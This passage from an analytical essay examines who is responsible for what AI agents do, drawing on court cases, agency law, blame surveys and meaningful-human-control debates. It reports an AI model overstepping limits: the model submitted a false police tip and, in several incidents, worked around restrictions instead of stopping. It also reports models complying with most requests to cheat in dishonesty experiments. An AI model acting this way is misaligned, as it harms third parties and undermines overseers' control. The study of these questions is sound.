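Judge Chesney had followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. It sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, whom the bank could turn away despite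 the friend's consent.

The judges in Amazon's case did not overrule *Power Ventures*. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the judges noted that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether Power was allowed to. Power had also caused messages to go out on Facebook directly. The browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) was at the other extreme, passively collecting data that Facebook had already sent to the user. The judges acknowledged that the Assistant does more than passively collect data.

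The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass) for what the Assistant does, and whether, on other facts, Perplexity's control over the Assistant could amount to entering Amazon's servers. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability if an agent has greater autonomy or communicates more directly with a website. Because the ruling concerned a temporary order, the court assessed only Amazon's chances of winning.

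Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, arguing that the judges should have deferred to the trial court's findings of fact, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers did, and that it now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. If Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, the finding that decided the appeal would no longer hold.

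### Objections to following the traffic

It is odd that so much depends on the route the traffic takes. Suppose two shoppers type the same instruction to buy a kettle, one into Comet and the other into an agent that runs a browser on its developer's servers. Each shopper chose the kettle, each agent chose the clicks, and the shoppers may not know where the software runs. Yet only the first shopper can rely on the court's reasoning. Developers are also moving their agents to their own servers, as Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, so the ruling could soon fit few of the products people use.

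Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. If a user may enter a website, the company behind her agent should presumptively inherit that permission for as long as the agent does what she asked. The company would lose the permission if it used her session for its own purposes, such as collecting prices for a rival shop. On the evidence so far, he thinks Perplexity has not done this and hid the Assistant from Amazon only to finish the tasks its users had set.

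Wu's proposal is more useful than routing for deciding whether the company should be allowed access, but it is less convincing about who gained access. If Amara sends a friend to the shop and lets him use her loyalty card, he is running her errand with her permission, but he is still the one who enters, and the shopkeeper can still ban him. Wu's proposal works for software mostly because a program isn't a second person whom a shop could ban separately. That brings back the question of whether the company behind the program is such a person.

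Perplexity has compared its Assistant to both a browser and an employee. In court, it likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address at checkout. In public, CX Dive reports, it accused Amazon of not believing in people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". The browser comparison helps Perplexity's case much more, because an employee who enters a place does so as a separate person.

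The California law also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include "causing input to" the computer. The judges said the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and they took that person to be the user. But two parties can cause the same input. The user caused the Assistant to go to Amazon, and Perplexity's instructions caused particular clicks there.

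The decision may also move the legal risk to the customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case below McCarthy's article, asks where it leaves Perplexity's users if they are the ones who access Amazon. The judges had worried about treating users as accomplices, and instead treated them as the main actors. Users with valid accounts face little risk under the CFAA because they are authorised to enter. They may still face risk under contract law, since the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service.

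Amazon has begun to invoke its customers' agreement to its terms. In September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and people who sent Muse shopping saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Wu writes that Amazon's terms let it close such customers' accounts, though nothing in the record suggests that it had closed any for using the Assistant. Few shops want to punish people for buying things, and that reluctance may protect users better than the law does. But it offers little protection to someone who can't use a mouse and has no other way to shop there.

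### Contracts and copies

Contract law settled a version of this question before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no human knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. Amara can therefore be bound to pay for the binoculars her agent chose for her brother, even though she first heard about them from him.

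The deciding feature is that she put the program to use. The official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and generally holds the person who employs it responsible for the results. Its drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The Act's rule is simpler than Ludwig's account of proxy agency, which would also require a seller to accept the agent in its role.

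In copyright law, who made a copy is a separate question from who authored the work. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*, television companies sued a cable operator whose customers could record programmes on machines at the operator's premises. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording, even though the operator owned the machines, kept them running and chose the channels.

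The judges contrasted asking a shop assistant for a copy with giving the command to a system that obeys automatically. The shop assistant decides to operate the machine and makes the copy, whereas with the automatic system nobody else's will comes between the customer's command and the copy. An AI agent fits neither description well. It has no will that the law recognises, but it does more than obey, since Amara's command left open what to buy.

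The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result in *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025, in a judgment that was open to appeal. GEMA, which manages song rights in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the training data and designed and operated the models, and because the models largely determined the content of the answers.

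The German judges gave much more weight than the American judges to what the company had done beforehand. Cablevision supplied its channels much as OpenAI supplied its training data, but the American judges thought that supply too remote from the individual recording. One could reconcile the rulings by saying that the person who determines the content makes the copy, since a cable customer gets exactly the programme she picks, while a short prompt leaves the words to the model. That distinction is weaker when a user asks for the lyrics of a particular song, because she has also picked what she wants. The rulings may also differ because the Munich court had already found that the lyrics were stored in the models, which no user had brought about.

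### When nobody asked for what the machine did

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. Nobody at Air Canada had told the chatbot to say so, but it answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page on the same website made clear, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

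In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages over inaccurate information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the chatbot was part of its website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the information there accurate. Moffatt was entitled to rely on that information without checking it against another page of the site.

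California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a similar argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the AI caused it autonomously. This doesn't make the defendant liable, because the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law also doesn't settle whose act caused the harm.

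Human assistants also do things nobody asked for, and agency law, the law on acting for others, has long dealt with such cases. If Amara sends her neighbour Ben to buy the kettle, his actual authority covers what she told him to do, what her words imply, and acts "necessary or incidental" to her objective, as he reasonably understands it. He can therefore pay for delivery, but he can't take out a loan in her name, even to buy her a better kettle.

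Two further rules can bind her when Ben goes too far:

- Apparent authority protects the seller. If Ben has bought things for her at the same shop for years, and she has not told the shop about a new limit of £40, it can hold her to a £60 kettle.
- Ratification depends on what she does afterwards. If she learns the material facts and keeps the kettle anyway, she adopts the purchase as if she had authorised it.

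Employers are also liable for harm that their employees do in the course of their work. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked a man down in London, apparently after going out of his way. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had taken a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". The jury found the master liable, even though it was the servant who had been driving.

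None of this applies directly to software. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law that Wu cites, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A tool can't hold authority, so it can't exceed it. This can leave a user worse off than someone who employs a human. If Ben orders a £900 kettle from a shop that has never heard of Amara, she can probably refuse to pay. If her AI agent does the same, the seller can argue that an order placed by her tool is her own order. The electronic transactions law gives some relief to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with *someone else's* program, but that isn't what happened to Amara. A court might also hold her to the order through apparent authority, since she gave the agent her account and saved card.

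### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed this and similar incidents on real websites, some run by government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It called their overall impact minimal.

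The person who started the model helped cause the false tip. On Davidson's view of action, what that person did could even be described as misinforming the police. The scope of the model's authority gives a reason not to extend the description that far. The table illustrates this with four invented instructions, each of which could lead to a false tip.

| Instruction | Did it cover sending a false tip? | Whose false tip is it? |
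|---|---|---|
| "Send the police a made-up tip about this murder" | Yes, expressly | The person's |
| "Fill in the form on this page and submit it", with a link to the tip site and no facts to enter | Probably, since the model had to enter something | The person's, though perhaps through carelessness |
| "Find out whether you can complete forms on websites" | Doubtful, because a sensible assistant would pick a harmless form or ask | The test is the person's, but the tip is hard to call hers |
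| "Summarise what is publicly known about this murder" | No | No person's |

Treating the model purely as a tool means attributing all four tips to the person who gave the instruction. That may be acceptable for deciding who pays for a kettle, because somebody has to bear the loss and the user is well placed to avoid it. It is much less plausible for a statement to the police. Someone who asked for a summary has told the police nothing, just as Lavin had not signed a will when his sister wrote his name without being asked. Anthropic classed the tip as unintended, which puts it in the lower half of the table.

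Criminal law points the same way because it depends on what a person knew. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. That would cover a person who told a model to make up a tip but not one who asked only for a summary, and the model can't be charged because it isn't a person. The police can therefore receive a false report without anyone having committed this offence.

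The comparison with employees still supports holding the company accountable. In most of the incidents Anthropic reported, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is closer to a detour than to a frolic. A driver who takes a forbidden road to finish a delivery is still on his employer's business. It seems reasonable to hold a company similarly accountable when it gives a model a task, even if no employee asked for the particular act and the company would have forbidden it.

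Anthropic is responsible for some of what happened, regardless of who the tip is attributed to. People at the company decided to run models with live internet access, which Anthropic has since suspended for all its internal evaluations. The company was also responsible for monitoring the model and telling the police what it had done. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

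## Blame and credit for what an AI carried out

A court can treat an AI agent as a tool and look for a person to hold responsible for what it did, but ordinary people often put some of the blame on the AI itself.

### How people divide the blame

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Henry Brown less when his AI system decided by itself to hack a bank than when he ordered the hacking. When he ordered it, they rated him 82 out of 100 for causing the losses and the AI 62. When he asked only for money and the AI decided to hack, they rated the AI 80 and Brown 51. The AI did the hacking both times, so its closeness to the harm can't explain the reversal. Participants also thought Brown was much less able to foresee the losses when he hadn't mentioned hacking (42 versus 81).

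In one version with the roles swapped, an AI asked a human only for money, and the human decided to hack the bank. Participants rated the human above 90 for causing the losses and the AI below 30. Brown, the human who made the same innocent request when the roles were not swapped, received 51, so people seem to expect more of a human who sets a goal than of an AI that does.

Another version added the AI's developer, a company that had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. Ratings of Brown fell, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. When the company had instead found the danger and released the AI anyway, and Brown had ordered the hacking, participants saw the company and Brown as similar causes but blamed Brown more.

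Brown's rating for causing the losses also fell, from 51 to 25, when the researchers described the same AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. He had made the same request, so the drop looks more like an effect of how many parties the story names than a considered view of his conduct.

These findings all come from variations on one story about one crime, read by people in the UK and the US who had nothing at stake. Those people also read explicitly that the AI "took the initiative" and that Brown never asked for a crime, whereas in real cases it is rarely so clear who decided what.

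### Full blame and reduced credit

When the result is good, people have to decide how much credit the user deserves. Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend their asymmetry between credit and blame roughly as follows:

1. A person can deserve blame for a bad outcome she never intended, if she was reckless or negligent.
2. To deserve credit for a good outcome, she must put in effort, show talent or make some sacrifice.
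3. A language model lets her produce good text with little of any of these.
4. It does not reduce the care she owes to the people her text might harm.
5. So using it can lower her credit while leaving her blame as high as before.

The second premise is nearly true by definition if credit means recognition of ability or effort. People thank someone who calls an ambulance, but they don't admire her for being able to dial. The third premise depends more on the case. A historian who spends a week checking and rebuilding an AI draft has put in a lot of effort, and the argument gives no reason to deny her credit for that work.

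Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether people judge this way. They surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore about a scenario in which Robin produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. In different versions, Robin writes the post without AI, uses a standard language model, or uses one trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. The post is either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used AI, with "n.s." marking differences that were not statistically significant.

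| Change from writing without AI | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, model trained on Robin's writing | −4.2 (n.s.) | −7.2 (n.s.) | −6.7 (n.s.) |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 (n.s.) | −3.1 (n.s.) |
| Blame, model trained on Robin's writing | +13.2 | +2.7 (n.s.) | +2.2 (n.s.) |

In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with unassisted writing, but people also gave Robin more credit for using the trained model than for using the standard one.

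The results for the standard model fit the argument well. Credit fell in all three countries, and blame didn't fall significantly in any of them. The changes in the table are better evidence than the fact that participants in every country gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one. They did that even when Robin used no AI, and they rated credit and blame on different scales.

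The result for the trained model is harder to explain, since Robin puts no more work into this post than with the standard model. Some participants said that the post still drew on Robin's own ideas. That is a good reason to give Robin credit if the useful parts came from Robin's earlier writing, but not if the training mainly taught the model Robin's favourite phrases.

People also seem to keep more credit for themselves when their helper is an AI than when it is a colleague. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with an AI or a colleague. The employees then divided the authorship on a seven-point scale. When the partner wrote half of the text, they rated a colleague as a roughly equal author but an AI as a secondary one. When the partner wrote all of it, they rated a colleague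 as the sole author but an AI as only the primary author.

This is consistent with the finding about Robin. Someone who uses AI may get less credit than if she had worked alone but more than if she had worked with a colleague, because some of the credit for the AI's part goes to nobody. However, the employees were dividing credit between themselves and a partner, so they had a motive to be generous to themselves, while participants in the other survey were judging a stranger.

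The employees gave several reasons, including that a human has to start the work, direct the AI and answer for the result. They also gave an AI more credit for a complete text it had written unasked than for one they had requested. Users therefore earned some credit by setting the goal, whereas in the story of the bank, blame hardly depended on whether Brown or the AI had set it.

The asymmetry seems mostly justified, because credit depends on what a result shows about a person's abilities, while blame depends on whether she took enough care. Pressing a button can show very little ability and still be very careless. But this argument only supports keeping blame the same, so the extra blame from British participants needs another explanation. They may have thought that skimming a chatbot's text was riskier than skimming one's own, which was reasonable in 2023, when the survey took place. If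 they simply disliked AI, the extra blame was a bias.

The asymmetry should also shrink as the user takes more care. An editor who checks every claim in an AI draft earns credit for its accuracy and deserves less blame than Robin if she misses an error. A rule that gave both of them full blame and no credit would remove much of the incentive to check. It would also encourage people to hide their use of AI, a worry that Earp and colleagues share.

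### The responsibility gap

Sometimes a careful user still gets a bad result. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that when the machine is one that learns, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for that result.

He argues that a person is responsible for what happens only if she has control over it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because she can learn from the instructions what it will do. If she burns down her house while using a candle normally, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. A learning machine undermines this division because it changes its own rules during use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.

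One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and this costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and occasional errors are part of how such a lift learns. He concludes that in a growing class of such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible, and that society is unlikely to give up the machines.

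In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, he considers blaming its designers, the officer who ordered its use, or the machine itself, and finds none of these options satisfactory. Since he thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

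*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects this conclusion and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. One argument against the conclusion is that if the weapon really makes its own decisions, it is unclear why it can't be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the decisions that matter are those of the people who built and deployed it. A defender of the responsibility gap can answer that a machine, like a small child who pulls a trigger, may select a target without understanding what is wrong with killing.

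A more practical reply is that people can control whether they use an unpredictable machine, even if they can't control what it does. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but she knows enough to keep it on a lead. Matthias partly accepts this, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings. This limits the responsibility gap to cases where everyone took reasonable care and still didn't foresee the harm. Blaming nobody seems right in some of those cases, as it does when a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

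Carro and Lagnado see their findings as evidence against the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans causally responsible when the AI had chosen the means. But Matthias asked whether such judgements are fair, and he was worried partly because people readily find a human to blame.

Others accept that there is a gap in blame and try to fill it. Some philosophers propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That would give victims someone to turn to, though agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers punishing the machine. The law can also make a company pay without proof that anyone there did wrong, as it often does with employers. This closes the gap in accountability even though the gap in blame remains, and accountability probably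 matters more to victims who need help with large medical bills.

If the rules don't settle who is responsible for what an AI did, the wrong people may be held responsible. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about accidental harm involving AI. After some training in what counts as legal fault, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent of them gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two stories. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

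One juror had given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Three possible ways of dividing the fault again show what is at stake:

| Second division | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| What this juror chose | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the law deducts the victim's share of the blame from her compensation, this juror's change of mind would cost a victim with a $100,000 loss another $15,000. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this shift was roughly what would happen if the AI's share were divided among the others in proportion to the blame they already had. In 26 of 95 verdicts, the company received less blame than that proportional division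 would have given it.

A juror who has to reassign 15 percent of the blame may also reconsider the case, so not all the changes have to be mistakes. But it is hard to see why learning that an AI has no legal standing should lead the juror to judge the victim more careless. Matthias later put the emphasis on companies. According to the Irish Times' *Unthinkable* (2023), he thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

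### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe a corresponding problem with credit for good results, which they call the achievement gap. Suppose a translator who used to turn novels into elegant Danish now supervises a model that does it. The translations are just as elegant, but perhaps no one, including her, can claim them as an achievement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who include Danaher and Nyholm, fear that more and more work will be like this, while people still take the blame for errors.

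A gap in credit is harder to fill than a gap in blame. A court can make a company pay for damage it didn't intend, but it can't make readers admire the translator for a skill she didn't use. She could earn credit for other work, such as catching a mistranslated joke or choosing which books deserve a Danish edition. Whether that makes up for the loss depends on how much skill the remaining work takes and whether anyone notices it. The engineers may also deserve credit for building the model, but that is a different achievement from translating a novel well.

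### Cheating through a machine

A user can also want the agent to do something wrong but prefer not to say so. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people report die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 1 as a 6 earned them an extra five cents.

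Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

| How the participant gave the instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls without a machine | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 1, report 6" | about 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
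| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, which let people choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Writing "if 1, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie, while turning a dial towards profit doesn't feel like one.

The figure for the dial needs some care because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would count as honest about 14 percent of the time. A middle setting may also look like a sensible compromise. The main findings held when the researchers measured the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Still, participants may have assumed that the experimenters allowed any setting they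 had put on the dial.

People who instructed the machine in ordinary language were more honest than those who used the dial. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. In the die game, they asked human helpers to cheat about as often as they asked AI models to. Some only hinted at it, such as one person quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), who told the agent to do what it thought right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

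AI and human helpers differed more in how often they complied than in the instructions they received. Three of the four AI models carried out 98 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die game, and the fourth carried out 79 percent. In a second game, where cheating on a tax took money from the Red Cross, the models complied about 60 percent of the time. Human helpers complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of such requests across the two games, even though they earned more by complying. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

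People used go-betweens to avoid feeling selfish long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people chose someone to share out money for them, and tended to pick whoever would give the least away. The paper also found that delegating to artificial agents can make people behave better in a game where a group has to contribute to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation seems to depend on the task and on how people give their instructions.

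### Does a vague instruction lessen the user's part?

Participants blamed Henry Brown much less when he only asked for money. The people who turned the dial to profit seem to have used a vague instruction to get a machine to lie for them. Brown and the dial users both set a goal and left the means to a machine, but there are many honest ways to make money, and the only way to earn more from a die roll is to misreport it. Someone who chooses a goal knowing there is only one way to reach it has also chosen that way. In such a case, the machine is closer to carrying out a decision than to making one.

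Most real instructions fall in between. Suppose Greta owns a flat and tells an AI agent, "Get the tenant out by June." The agent could offer the tenant money or help him find another place. Instead it sends him a forged court order, and he leaves. Greta didn't choose the forgery, so she is less to blame than if she had asked for one. How much less depends on what she knew and whether she deliberately avoided finding out more.

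If the agent had forged a letter to her previous tenant and she gave it the same instruction again, she could hardly claim to be surprised. The same goes if she suspected something and stopped reading the agent's messages so that she could later deny knowing. In both cases she is to blame for leaving the instruction vague, because she is using the vagueness to get a result she wouldn't openly ask for. If she never thought about how the agent might do it, she may be negligent, which is a lesser fault. If the agent had a long record of behaving decently and she had told it to stay within the law, she may deserve no blame at all, though she should still put things right for the tenant.

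One objection is that nobody tells a human assistant not to forge court orders, and having to list every forbidden means would defeat much of the purpose of delegating. But people can leave these prohibitions unsaid partly because a human assistant is fairly likely to refuse, as many did in the die game even when it cost them money. Whether Greta may rely on an AI agent in the same way depends on how such agents are known to behave.

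A warning may not be enough either. When Köbis and colleagues reminded the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, most of them usually kept cheating. Forbidding the specific act at the end of the user's own instruction worked best, but Greta can't be expected to know that. If she wrote "be honest" and the agent forged the letter anyway, she had tried to prevent it, and more of the blame belongs to the company for selling her an agent on which a request like hers had so little effect.

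## Meaningful human control

Greta's agent could have shown her the forged court order before sending it, giving her a chance to stop it. Having a person approve a machine's actions in advance is the most obvious way to keep people responsible for them. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people direct a system closely enough to be properly responsible for its actions. The idea comes from a debate about weapons, in which many people doubted that approval was enough.

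### Why approval may not be enough

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s, as governments began to discuss weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, quote the principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms" should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required.

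The word "meaningful" was meant to set a stricter requirement than having an operator somewhere "in the loop". An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on isn't deciding anything, even though the weapon can't fire without her. Cao distinguishes causal control, which is being able to intervene, from normative control, which also requires that the intervention be informed and justified.

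Even a conscientious operator may struggle to exercise meaningful control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual difficulties: she knows only what the system shows her, she has little time, the way information is presented can bias her, and people tend to accept what a machine proposes. More time would help, but armed forces use these systems largely to save time.

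Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argued that commanders can have enough control without this if they follow proper targeting procedures when they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require being close to the event, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure control, because a commander may have a duty to understand a weapon and still not understand it.

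### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they adapt from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. By "system" they mean the people and the machines together.

- **Tracking:** the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate the person from the result.
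- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold her to account for its effects.

Tracking concerns what would happen if circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It answered correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

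Suppose Edda, a sheep farmer, buys a gate that uses a camera to shut out wolves. Two versions of the gate separate the conditions:

| The gate | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| It shuts whenever it sees snow. Edda knows this, uses it anyway and accepts that she will answer for the results. | Fails | Passes |
| It shuts for wolves and opens for dogs in any weather. The engineers understand it but think only Edda answers for it. She accepts that, but has no way to learn what it can do. | Passes | Fails |

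If the first gate locks Edda's husky out in a blizzard, it is clear who is to blame, but the gate was never doing what she wanted. The second gate does what she wants, but if an update makes it react to snow, the engineers will expect Edda to notice, and she won't know what to look for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

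The phrase "in a position to understand" is the weakest part of the tracing condition. A commander who has a 600-page manual and an hour to read it might technically satisfy the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent this by asking for training, and for evidence about what people in that role can do.

Neither condition requires good intentions. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians, because she doesn't care about the difference, the weapon tracks her reasons and the attack traces back to her. On this account, she has meaningful control and is committing a crime.

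### Office decisions that a computer prepares

The same problem arises in more ordinary settings under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. European regulators have said that a token human gesture doesn't exempt a company from the rule, so paying a clerk to click "confirm" would not be enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

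The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant couldn't get an explanation of her score, because the lender hadn't calculated it and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

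One could check whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score by changing only the score and seeing whether the lender's answer changes, much as Leila's friend checked who decided on her refunds. But a lender might follow a score closely because its staff check the files and find that the score is usually right. The phrase "draws strongly" doesn't clearly distinguish that lender from one whose staff never open the files.

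The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful". It also permits many more fully automated decisions than before, if people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

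Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires those who design high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to let human overseers understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices.

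Article 14 is mostly about tracing, since its purpose is to ensure that somebody understands the system. Experiments are needed to find out whether that person then corrects the system's mistakes.

### How often reviewers catch errors

How often a reviewer disagrees with the machine is a poor measure of how good she is. Suppose a system decides 1,000 applications and gets 25 wrong. One clerk reads the files and overturns 20 of the 25 wrong decisions and no others. Another overturns 20 decisions at random and catches, on average, 0.5 errors. Both agreed with the system 98 percent of the time. Researchers can tell such clerks apart by planting errors and counting how many each clerk catches.

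Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested automation bias in diagnosis with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73 percent, against 85 percent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, scores there dropped by about 23 points, so the doctors resisted a good deal of the bad advice. But the training didn't make them immune, which is discouraging for a law that relies on overseers being aware of the danger.

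In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. The qualified candidates were equally good but differed in apparent race. Without AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in some conditions up to 90 percent of the time.

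Participants had little at stake, and real recruiters might be more careful, but care may not be enough to prevent this kind of error. If two candidates are equally good, either choice is acceptable, so a recruiter who checks each recommendation will find nothing wrong. The bias is visible only across many decisions, so requiring a person to approve each one can't catch it. Having one person review the totals once a month might reveal it.

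The effort of correcting errors can also make people less likely to catch them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Hanna had the same incentive to let errors pass when she checked her message to Jonas. In the study, people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, but paying for accuracy had no consistent effect.

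These results suggest that the value of human review depends on details that the word "approval" doesn't convey, such as whether the reviewer has her own source of information and how much work it is to say no.

### The agreement in Geneva

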